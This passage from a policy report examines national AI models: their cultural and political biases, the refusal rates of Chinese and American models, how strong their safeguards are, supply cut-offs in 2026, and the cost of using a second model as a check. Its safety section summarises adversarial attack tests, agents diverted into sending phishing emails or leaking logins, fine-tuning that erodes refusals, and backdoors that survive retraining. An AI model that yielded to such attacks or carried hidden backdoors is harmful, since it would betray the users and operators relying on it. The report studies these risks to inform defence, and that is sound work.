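Advice from American models, the only ones tested, showed a similar lean. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini ten dilemmas from users in ten countries, including an arranged marriage and a conflict between career and parents. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same country. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria. For Japan it was −0.43, because the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than surveys show them to be. The measure is rough because it compares each dilemma with a single survey question. The arranged marriage dilemma, for example, was compared with a question about divorce.

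Earlier studies did find a difference by origin. Xuelin Liu and others reported in 2024 that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist ones. Liu's team used 30 Chinese university students as its human comparison group and treated them as a stand-in for Western opinion. Also in 2024, Jivan and others compared eight models and found the American ones less collectivist than the Chinese ones.

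These results don't necessarily contradict Haslett and colleagues. A Chinese model can be more collectivist than an American one and still be much closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The positive d on the World Values Survey is in the same direction as the older studies' results, but the difference is small. The models have also changed since those studies, and Chinese developers may have moved closer to American ones.

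### Narrow rules and shared judgement

Rules could make models differ strongly on the subjects the rules name, while shared text and training methods keep the models' general judgement similar. The choice of survey questions supports this explanation. Haslett and colleagues left out World Values Survey questions on security and political regimes because Chinese answers were missing for some of them. Their surveys therefore didn't cover the subjects on which Chinese rules are strictest, while Pan and Xu asked almost entirely about those subjects.

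If the explanation is right, the difference should be smaller on unregulated subjects, and it mostly is. The gap Pan and Xu found narrowed on less sensitive topics, and the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused far less often when the place was foreign. For non-political requests, such as those about a charity book drive, asking for help with organising raised refusals by only 8 points.

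But the same models still refused 24% of requests about foreign democracies, while the American models refused none. No Chinese rule obviously requires a model to refuse a request about a petition in Canada. DeepSeek also declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao. A company has good reason to censor broadly if it faces penalties for censoring too little but none for censoring too much.

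Regulation is a weaker explanation for the differences in limits among models under the same rules. Among the Chinese models Pan and Xu tested, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 60%. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models hundreds of sensitive questions, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered plainly that China violates human rights. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports a test by the German company Aleph Alpha on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, and otherwise refused, deflected or repeated the official line. Regulation evidently pushes developers to limit what their models say about politics, but leaves them plenty of room to decide how much.

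Legal rules don't explain two other findings well. American models refused 23% of requests about China but almost none about other places, although Chinese rules do not bind their developers. Part of the cause may be Chinese web text in the training data, or safety training that discourages answers that could put a protester at risk. Jais and Silma differed from Western models on a wide range of political figures, which looks more like a general outlook than a list of banned topics.

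The explanation therefore fits the contrast between China and the United States reasonably well and the Gulf models poorly. A stronger test would give the same models both a moral survey and Liu and colleagues' requests, then repeat both after a regulator adds a new subject to its list. If refusals on that subject rose sharply while the survey answers did not change, rules would be the natural explanation for the refusals.

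### What a model from a rival country adds

Even a difference limited to one subject can help someone who needs an answer on that subject. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests about China, and the American models refused 22.9%. If a user asked a randomly chosen Chinese model and then an American one, the American model would help with at least 63% of all requests after the Chinese model had refused them. The figure would be 63% if the American model refused only requests that the Chinese model had also refused.

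If refusals count as errors, the errors of two models with these refusal rates can have a correlation of at most 0.22. In Herambourg and colleagues' test of everyday calculations, every pair of chatbots had a correlation of at least 0.38. On this subject, differences in origin make models' errors independent to a degree that is hard to find elsewhere.

The benefit was one-sided because the American models refused no questions about foreign democracies. The Chinese models had no gaps to fill there and only added refusals of their own. The experiment did not include other countries that restrict speech, and American models have gaps on some of those.

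In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, most of them American. It asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries. The requests came from Australia, where those laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against Thailand's king and mentioned the Thai law against insulting the monarch.

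The average doesn't show how much companies differ. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and Thailand's king, but wrote every one against Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no flyers or poems about any country. The board used few prompts and couldn't identify the causes, and models' stated reasons for refusing are not reliable evidence. Still, a user whose request Claude refused could have used another American model and didn't need a foreign one.

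Models from rival countries can also have similar refusal rates. *Model Audit*, a 2026 follow-up to Waight and colleagues' research on state media, asked newer models questions about political leaders. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.8%, often citing a policy of non-interference when the leader was not Chinese. These rates don't show whether the two models refused the same questions, which someone choosing a second model would need to know.

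Users know to look elsewhere when a model refuses to answer, but they have no reason to doubt an answer that omits something until they ask a second model. If one model calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist and another calls him a Chinese dissident, users can see that at least one is wrong, though they still need a reliable source to find out which.

Noels and colleagues conclude that the public needs models from many regions and with many outlooks, since no neutral standard exists for what a model should mention. This variety helps people only if they can use several models. A Russian who uses GigaChat alongside a foreign model gets a second account of events. But a Russian who has to replace the foreign model with GigaChat will probably get more refusals when asking about Russian politicians, even though GigaChat adds to the variety of models worldwide.

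## Safety weaknesses: inherited and new

Models can also fail by helping with requests they should refuse, such as a request for a fake identity document. A national model may have inherited this weakness from its base model, or local adaptation may have damaged refusals that worked in the base model. If the developer trained the model from scratch, it may have introduced the weakness itself.

Whether a weakness is inherited or new matters to anyone who wants a second model as protection. A Thai model that inherits a weakness from Llama fails on the same requests as Llama. If adaptation creates the weakness, the two models differ, but only because the Thai one got worse. Only a model with separately trained weights can fail independently of Llama, and even then the difference may just be a poorer safeguard. Suppose Llama answers 15 of 100 harmful requests, and another model answers the same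 15 and 40 more. The second model differs from Llama on 40 requests but adds no protection, because it refuses none of the requests that Llama answers.

### Attacks on nine models

Chae and colleagues tested safeguards as well as cultural knowledge. They chose ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They produced 75 adversarial versions of each, which gave 750 prompts per model.

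| Model | Developer | Harmful answers to the plain requests (of 10) | Harmful answers under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta (US) | 1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta (US) | 0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba (China) | 0 | 32.3 |
| Typhoon, from Llama 3 8B | SCBX (Thailand) | 1 | 34.0 |
| EXAONE 3 7.8B | LG (South Korea) | 1 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral (France) | 2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba (China) | 0 | 61.5 |
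| Nordic model, from Llama 3 8B | AI Sweden | 5 | 70.8 |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral (France) | 2 | 73.6 |

According to the paper's text, the two adapted models failed about two to three times as often as Llama 3 8B, but the ratios from its counts are 2.2 for the Thai model and 4.5 for the Nordic one. Llama 3 8B failed on only 117 prompts, so neither model can have inherited most of its failures. At least 138 of the Thai model's 255 failures and 414 of the Nordic model's 531 were new.

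Chae and colleagues associate failure rates of 32% to 74% with smaller companies that are strong at home but have limited global reach. That description doesn't fit Alibaba, whose Qwen2-7B had the lowest rate in the range. Qwen2-72B failed nearly twice as often as Qwen2-7B, so larger models were not always safer. Meta was the only American developer in this test, so its low rates may not hold for other American companies.

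The 750 prompts are weaker evidence than they seem because they are versions of only ten requests. A model that refuses one more request in all its versions lowers its failure rate by ten percentage points. Two of the requests ask for essays defending colonialism and slavery, which a history teacher might reasonably want for a debate. These two requests could account for up to 20 points of any model's rate. The study also tested models from 2024 with one automated attack method, and other attacks might rank the models differently. The gap between Llama and the Nordic model is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the 18-point gap between Llama and the Thai model is less certain.

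LG's EXAONE does not derive from Llama, so its failures are more likely to be independent of Llama's. EXAONE would have refused about 74 of the 117 prompts that got past Llama 3 8B if the two models' failures were independent, and none if it failed on all the same prompts and others besides. The published totals fit both possibilities. In either case, Llama refused at least 157 of the 274 prompts that got past EXAONE, so Llama would be more useful as a check on EXAONE than the reverse.

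### How further training weakens refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse requests in post-training, and its refusals depend on the same weights as everything else it writes. Training on local text changes those weights to predict that text better, and may not preserve the refusals.

Let g₁ be the gradient of the penalty on the local examples, which is the direction in weight space that raises the penalty fastest. Let g₂ be the gradient for a set of correct refusals. A small training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg₁, so the penalty on the refusals changes by about

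−η(g₁ · g₂)

The step also makes the refusals more likely if the dot product is positive, and less likely if it is negative. For ordinary news text the dot product may be close to zero, although many small changes can still add up. Sample conversations in which the assistant helps with every request are more likely to give a negative value, even if they contain nothing harmful, because they raise the probability of starting any answer with help.

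Chae and colleagues cite research by Qi and others (2023) that found the same trade-off, in which fine-tuning improved performance but increased risk. Developers can counter this effect by mixing refusals into the training data, much as they add English and mathematics to preserve other abilities. According to Chae and colleagues, the publications on Typhoon and AI Sweden's models document no safety measures.

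An adapted model may also lack refusals because its developer started from a version of the base model that had no post-training. The developer then had to teach refusals itself and did so less thoroughly than the original company. The failure rates can't distinguish this from erosion of existing safety training, but in both cases the national developer has to do its own safety training and test the result.

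Deliberate changes carry a similar risk. A team that tunes a Chinese model to answer political questions, as Sakana did with Kimi K2.6, could also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so the team would need to test both behaviors.

### Weaknesses that survive adaptation

Attacks found on one model often work on others, and shared ancestry probably makes this more likely. For example, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a publicly known attack on DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even if the original developer fixes such a weakness in its next release, adapted models already in use keep the old weights, so each national team has to fix the weakness itself or repeat its adaptation on the new version.

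Planted flaws can be harder to remove. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even training designed to remove unsafe behaviour. In another experiment, a specially built backdoor passed from a teacher model to its student through distillation. These results show that renaming a model and training it further doesn't guarantee that it is free of flaws. But researchers planted all of these flaws on purpose, so the experiments don't show that ordinary weaknesses are as persistent.

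Chang and colleagues, of Cisco and the start-up VAIL, also measured how much of a base model's general behaviour remains after another company adapts it. They studied 46 of Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which use Qwen or Llama weights. For each one, they searched a catalogue of 1,159 models for the 100 that responded most similarly to a fixed set of inputs.

| Starting weights | Nemotron models | Share of Qwen among the 100 most similar models (%) |
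|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 27 | 28.1 |
| Nvidia's own | 10 | 20.4 |
| Llama | 9 | 3.9 |

Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue, so Nvidia's Qwen-based models resembled Qwen almost twice as often as expected by chance. A separate comparison of weights ranked the three groups in the same order. Models with Nvidia's own weights also resembled Qwen more often than expected, perhaps because Nvidia used Qwen to generate some of their training data. The study measured general resemblance and did not test whether the models fail on the same harmful requests.

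The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A backdoor is one example, though an American base model could contain one too.

### Government tests of Chinese models

*EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are also evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. Running a model on local infrastructure keeps the data there, but the model's safeguards still need testing.

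The most detailed public results come from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. Under a common attack, the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Agents using the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, some of the diverted agents sent phishing emails or gave away login details.

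CAISI is not a neutral party, and the commerce secretary used these results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". It also matters how CAISI ran the models. It tested downloaded DeepSeek weights rather than the company's own service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own servers but reached the American models through online services with their extra filters switched on. The comparison therefore favours the American models as a test of how well each developer trained its model to refuse. It is more relevant to a ministry choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and an American service, because the ministry would have to supply any extra filters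 for the Chinese model.

GLM-5.2's results were mixed:

- It refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even under attack.
- It refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw.
- It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models.
- None of 31 publicly known attacks managed to divert its agents, although American closed models held out longer against attacks tailored to each model.

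GLM-5.2 appeared to have stronger safeguards than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested. Country of origin is therefore a poor guide to a model's safeguards, and a buyer needs test results for the particular model. These results describe the model as released, before any new owner trains it to stop refusing requests.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had one of the same gaps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. The evaluators had switched off the American models' extra filters to measure their full ability, so the results can't be used to compare how often the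 models refuse.

Two models can lack the same safeguard without common ancestry. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from competing companies, and both help with exploit development. Shared weights or a shared teacher could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that neither company trained its model to refuse such tasks.

### Safeguards in local languages

A national developer might make a model safer in the local language than a global developer would. Most safety training probably uses English examples, and a model's behaviour can vary with the language. In one test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

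An international network of government AI safety institutes tested how well models' refusals carry over between languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The network gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around safeguards. Human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

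On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10% to 15% of the English results. The models did worst on attempts to get around safeguards, where the acceptable rate fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, however, English answers were acceptable less often than those in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

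The 10% to 15% loss from changing the language is smaller than the increase in failures that Chae and colleagues found in the adapted models. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so the comparison is rough. Still, a country that replaces a well-protected global model with a poorly protected national one could easily lose more safety than it gains from better local-language training.

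Changing the language also changes which requests get past a model's safeguards. In Cantonese, the models were about as likely to fail where they had succeeded in English as to succeed where they had failed. Across all the languages, more than 80% of the mismatches with English came from real differences in the answers rather than from reviewers' judgement. One model can therefore fail on partly different requests in two languages, so this variation doesn't require a second developer.

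The pattern is less clear when models act as agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) tested two models in nine languages on about 160 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because of the better model, and no language was consistently safer across risks. Many failures involved no harmful action. In English, for example, the agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks, and these also counted as failures.

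These tests provide little evidence on whether national models protect local users better. Mistral Large is a sovereign model by Chae and colleagues' definition, but Vij and colleagues anonymised the results, so readers can't tell which scores belong to it. *IndicSafe* (2026) tests ten models with 6,000 prompts in 12 Indian and other South Asian languages, but the models come from companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and none is Indian. The best sign of a local advantage is still Upstage's own comparison of Korean conversations, in which its model led on safety, but it covered ordinary use, not attacks.

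A better test would use requests written for the country instead of translations. Vij and colleagues found that literal translation could leave Japanese names in a Telugu prompt, and that some requests meant to be harmful became legitimate under Canadian law. A Korean developer is more likely to know the scams that target Korean pensioners and the privacy rules Korean companies must follow. Global models may have learned little about either, so a national model could have an advantage.

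Such a test would also need human reviewers who speak the language. Vij and colleagues found that human reviewers and an AI judge disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The AI judge often approved answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help. For agents, Seah and colleagues found disagreement rates of 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language. A national developer that relies only on an AI judge could therefore believe its local safeguards are stronger than they are.

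## When a national model is a useful backup or check

A national model with foreign base weights and mediocre safeguards can still be useful for some jobs. A backup has to keep working when a foreign supplier cuts off access, changes its terms or breaks down. It needs separate control and hosting, but it can make the same errors as the foreign model. A check has to catch another model's errors while that model is still running, so it has to make different errors and be capable enough to be right when the other model is wrong.

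| | Backup | Check |
|---|---|---|
| When people use it | The foreign model is unavailable | The foreign model works but may be wrong |
| What must be separate | Legal control, hosting, staff | Errors |
| Skill required | Enough for essential work | Close to the foreign model's on the subject |
| Value of a renamed foreign model | High | Almost none |
| Main running cost | Spare capacity for emergencies | A second answer to every question, and people to settle disputes |

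### Supply cut-offs in 2025 and 2026

For years, US controls on AI exports applied mainly to chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that these controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Cloud services were also a concern. In 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any order to suspend its services in Europe, and Amazon has made a similar promise, which suggests that such an order is possible.

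On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to it and to a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic said it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud unit was also asked to revoke access in every region. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

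Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, describes alarm among European and Canadian leaders at the shutdown. In India, the shutdown revived an argument over whether the country should build its own models or use existing ones. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to use open-source models instead.

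The episode is weaker evidence for national models than the reaction suggests. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. A ministry that relied on Fable 5 could have moved to an older Claude model the same evening. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A second American supplier can provide cover if the first company's servers fail, but it may not help against US restrictions because the government can restrict both companies.

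China may restrict supply as well. Its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology.
- They would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.
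- Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.
- Future open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, pending final rules. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft therefore doesn't amount to a ban. But Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

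The American order and the Chinese draft would affect different users. The American order stopped people from using a model online but would not have affected weights already on a foreign server. The Chinese draft would restrict technology transfer, not online use. A team that has built on Qwen or Kimi can keep running its current copy, but it may have to wait for the next version or do without it.

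Suppliers' ordinary business decisions can also cause trouble. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that the large American companies often replace or retire a model within months to about a year. The licence for Meta's first Llama model barred commercial use, which helped persuade Singapore's SEA-LION team to train its own first version.

### What a national model still needs from abroad

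A government can own a model's weights and still depend on foreign companies to run it or train its successor.

| Foreign input | Usual suppliers | What stops if they withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Online access to a model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | The service, at once |
| Rented cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Every model that runs there |
| Processors | Nvidia | Expansion and replacement, though installed chips keep running |
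| Base weights | Meta, Alibaba, Google, Moonshot | New versions, though existing copies keep running |
| Teacher models and datasets | Mostly American and Chinese developers | Parts of the next round of training |

Almost every program relies on Nvidia chips. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) lists the hardware used in seven early government-backed efforts. Six used Nvidia chips, and two of those, in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, rented them from Amazon. Only Japan's Fugaku-LLM ran on a domestic design, from Fujitsu. Among the newer models in Lu and colleagues' cost table, Apertus, Falcon-H1 and Mistral Large 3 were also trained on Nvidia processors, using between 3,000 and about 4,100 each.

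Some products sold as sovereign leave this dependence in place. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the construction of "AI factories", its ready-made data centres, by June 2026. They conclude that American companies' sovereignty packages often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on those companies. For example, Microsoft lets customers keep their own encryption keys so that it can't read their data. But Microsoft still operates the machines, so customers would lose the service if Microsoft suspended it.

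Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a country may be able to make or stockpile enough for that purpose. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that Upstage won credit in the Korean contest for using processors from FuriosaAI, a domestic company.

The cheapest serious backup is probably an open-weight model on machines that no foreign company can switch off, with staff who have practised moving essential services to it. The model needn't be national. Chavez points out that open releases can reduce the harm to a country that loses access to foreign models by providing a substitute. A Swiss or Emirati model could serve that purpose in Nairobi as well as in Zurich or Abu Dhabi. A national model is the better backup where the available open models handle the local language badly. Even then, it may not cost much. Votee AI's founder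 told Gordon that the company trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Serving as a check is harder than serving as a backup. Suppose a leading model errs on 5% of an office's cases, and the office wants a second model to review its answers. It could use a rival leading model that also errs on 5% of cases and whose errors correlate with the first model's at φ = 0.6, or a national model that errs on 15% but has a φ of only 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured φ between national and leading models on office work.

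The share of cases on which both models are wrong is p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For the rival, this is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475, or 3.1%. For the national model, it is 0.0075 + 0.3 × 0.0778, also 3.1%. With either reviewer, the leading model would be wrong and the reviewer right in 1.9% of all cases, so each reviewer would expose 190 errors in 10,000 cases.

The national model raises more false alarms than the rival. The share of cases in which exactly one model is wrong is p₁ + p₂ minus twice the share in which both are wrong, which is 3.8% with the rival and 13.8% with the national model. Somebody has to settle each of these disputes, and at ten minutes each, those in 10,000 cases would take about 63 hours with the rival and 230 hours with the national model. Either would lead to the same 190 corrections. Staff would also find the leading model right in 86% of its disputes with the national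 model, and might soon stop looking carefully.

| Reviewer | Error rate | φ | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Disputes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival leading model | 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.0 |
| National model | 15% | 0.3 | 3.1% | 13.8% | 7.2 |
| Better national model, errors as different as before | 10% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 10.1% | 4.0 |
| Better national model, errors converging | 10% | 0.45 | 3.4% | 8.1% | 5.2 |
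| National model as accurate as the leader, errors still different | 5% | 0.3 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 2.0 |

Improving a national model helps only if its errors stay different from the leading model's. A national model with a 10% error rate shares fewer failures with the leading model than the rival does, as long as φ stays below about 0.40. If φ rises to 0.45, the improved model catches fewer of the leading model's errors than the weaker version did, though it also causes fewer disputes. If the national model reaches 5% errors and a φ of 0.6, it has become another rival leading model. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that some convergence is likely.

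A low φ can be a sign that the national model is weak. If the leading model fails on 5% of cases and the national model on 15%, φ can't exceed about 0.55, even if the national model fails on every case the leading model does. A φ of 0.3 is more than half that maximum.

The calculation assumes yes-or-no decisions. Where many answers are possible, some of the shared failures would show up as disputes too.

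The result changes if the national model is more accurate on a particular subject. Suppose that on questions of local law the leading model and its rival each err on 15% of cases, and their errors are still correlated with a φ of 0.6. The national model errs on 10%, and its errors are correlated with the leading model's with a φ of 0.3. In 1,000 cases, the leading model makes 150 errors. The rival would be right on 51 of these and the national model on 103. The national model would cause 156 disputes, or about 1.5 for every error caught, compared with 2 for the rival. An office might therefore benefit from sending the national model only the cases that depend on local knowledge.

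### The capability gap

In late summer 2026, Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best Korean result, compared with 63 for Claude Opus, 62 for Fable 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6. Money Today reports that meeting the 95% target in South Korea's contest would have required a score above 57. Motif reached about 75% of the top score, and the three teams that stayed in the contest reached 49% to 59%.

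Index points don't convert directly into error rates on office work, and the gap may be much smaller on routine tasks. Votee's founder argues that governments, the most likely customers for sovereign models, don't need the most powerful ones. That is a good argument for a backup, which only has to draft letters and answer common questions until normal service returns, but a poor one for a check, which has to be right on cases a leading model gets wrong.

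A national model can also become less useful as a check if the leading model improves and the national model does not. Suppose the leading model in the example cuts its error rate from 5% to 2%, while the national model's stays at 15% and it is still right in 38% of the cases the leading model gets wrong. Staff would then have to settle about 19 disputes for each error they caught, instead of 7.

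The Korean science ministry responded to the gap by considering whether to concentrate its budget on one developer. This would leave South Korea with fewer models, but one might be strong enough to be useful. A country that wants a check on an American model may gain more from one accurate model than from four that nobody trusts when they disagree with the American one.

### Models that people don't use

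A national model that nobody deploys adds no diversity. Lu and colleagues advise governments to ask whether people will choose a national model, and keep choosing it, before paying for one. They cite a 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an American investment firm, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held 88% of the market for models that businesses access through APIs.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use, measures how concentrated each use is among suppliers. It is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. Divided by 10,000, the index gives the probability that two randomly chosen requests go to the same supplier, which makes it a rough measure of monoculture. A few commercial suppliers dominate several uses, including translation, programming, and legal and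 health questions.

Suppose three foreign suppliers share a market equally, so the probability that two randomly chosen users have the same supplier is 33.3%. A national model that takes 3% of the market, drawn evenly from all three, lowers that probability only to 31.5%. One that takes a quarter of the market lowers it to 25%. These figures overstate the benefit of a national model that shares weights with one of the foreign models, because two suppliers can sell nearly the same model.

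The third version of SEA-LION had 70 billion weights, but users in Southeast Asia found large models too expensive to run, so its developers reduced the fourth to 27 billion. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its agencies to use the national model for everything, and both also use commercial and open-source models.

A government could use a national model as a check even if most citizens never used its chatbot. For example, the model could review tax letters or benefit decisions in areas where tests show that it catches errors.

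### Buying or building

Lu and colleagues' framework compares seven ways to acquire a model on seven points: sovereignty; privacy, safety and security; cost; economic development; resources and sustainability; fit with national conditions; and how costs and abilities change over time. The table below adds the distinction between a backup and a check.

| Way to acquire a model | Value as a backup | Value as a check on the main foreign model |
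|---|---|---|
| Pay a vendor per use | None in a cut-off by that vendor | Good, if it is a strong rival |
| Buy a dedicated copy from a vendor | Depends on licence and hosting | Good, if it is a strong rival |
| Buy a model and connect it to local documents | Depends on licence and hosting | Fewer errors on local facts, many of the same errors in reasoning |
| Buy a base model and fine-tune it | Depends on licence and hosting | Probably small |
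| Share a domestic data centre with a foreign company | Fair | Small, if the model is foreign |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Good | Varies with the amount and kind of training |
| Train from scratch | Good, if hosting is secure | Uncertain, with the most room for difference |

A country that mainly wants a check on an American model may do best to buy access to another strong foreign model, at least for subjects without a local element. Whichever route a government takes, Lu and colleagues also recommend that it buy software, chips, expertise and energy from several suppliers.

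Adapting a model takes far less computation than training one. The 70-billion-weight SEA-LION took about 76,000 processor-hours to adapt from Llama, while the first Apertus of the same size took about 6 million to train, nearly 80 times as many. DeepSeek's published figures imply a price of $2 per processor-hour, which would put SEA-LION at about $150,000 and Apertus at $12 million. Developers also run many experiments before the final run, and Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total computation is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. This would raise the figure for Apertus to between $14 million and $48 million, excluding salaries and data.

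Boston Consulting Group (BCG) argues that most countries should not spend this money. TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for ‘AI sovereignty’ are ‘doomed,’ analyst says* describes a BCG report that calls full AI sovereignty largely an illusion. Government budgets are often tiny compared with those of private companies, so national models are likely to stay behind. BCG recommends "AI resilience", meaning the ability to use AI widely whoever owns it. Its example is a South Korean voucher scheme that has given smaller companies up to $140,000 each to adopt AI tools from approved vendors.

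The argument is strong against countries that hope to match the leading laboratories, but less convincing as a plan for resilience. A factory with a voucher-funded tool benefits from AI today, but if the tool runs on an American model, the voucher won't keep it working after an order like the one in June. The scheme could also make the monoculture worse if thousands of companies spend their vouchers on tools that use the same few models.

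A national model may also be poorly built. Lu and colleagues cite a legal chatbot that New York City spent more than $600,000 developing and then shut down because its advice was unreliable. They suggest that, for legal questions, a reliable commercial model with access to official documents may be safer than a locally built one.

Their main argument for building is that a team learns to train models by doing it. A country that waits accumulates what they call "capability debt", which makes it harder to catch up later even if computing gets cheaper. A small investment in pilot models, local tests and data pipelines preserves the option to build. Singapore's team got this kind of practice by training the first SEA-LION models, which had only 3 billion and 7 billion weights, before it turned to adapting stronger open models.

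Some of Lu's co-authors led the work on SEA-LION and Apertus, so they have reason to value that experience. But even if the national model is weak, a country with people who can train and test models is better able to judge a vendor's claims, repair an adapted model's safeguards and move services to a new base. Whether this skill is worth the cost depends on whether those people stay, and Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead engineer can delay a project by months or years.

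They advise governments to set triggers in advance for reopening the decision, such as a widening capability gap, better open models, new regulations or a change in a vendor's prices or policies. The events of 2026 would have set off several of these triggers at once. The June shutdown strengthened the case for a backup, but the Korean results made trying to match the leaders harder to justify.

### Paying for real difference

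A government that wants its model to serve as a check can write that aim into its funding rules. Most of the measures below are based on what developers have disclosed or researchers have measured, but nobody has tried them together.

A funder could first require developers to disclose a model's base weights, any borrowed components, the teacher models that generated its synthetic data, and its main datasets. To verify the claims about weights, auditors would need copies of the model saved throughout training. Requiring developers to train from scratch would be cruder, since it could exclude a useful adapted model and admit one trained mostly on Qwen's answers. Disclosure would let a buyer avoid using one Llama-based model to check another.

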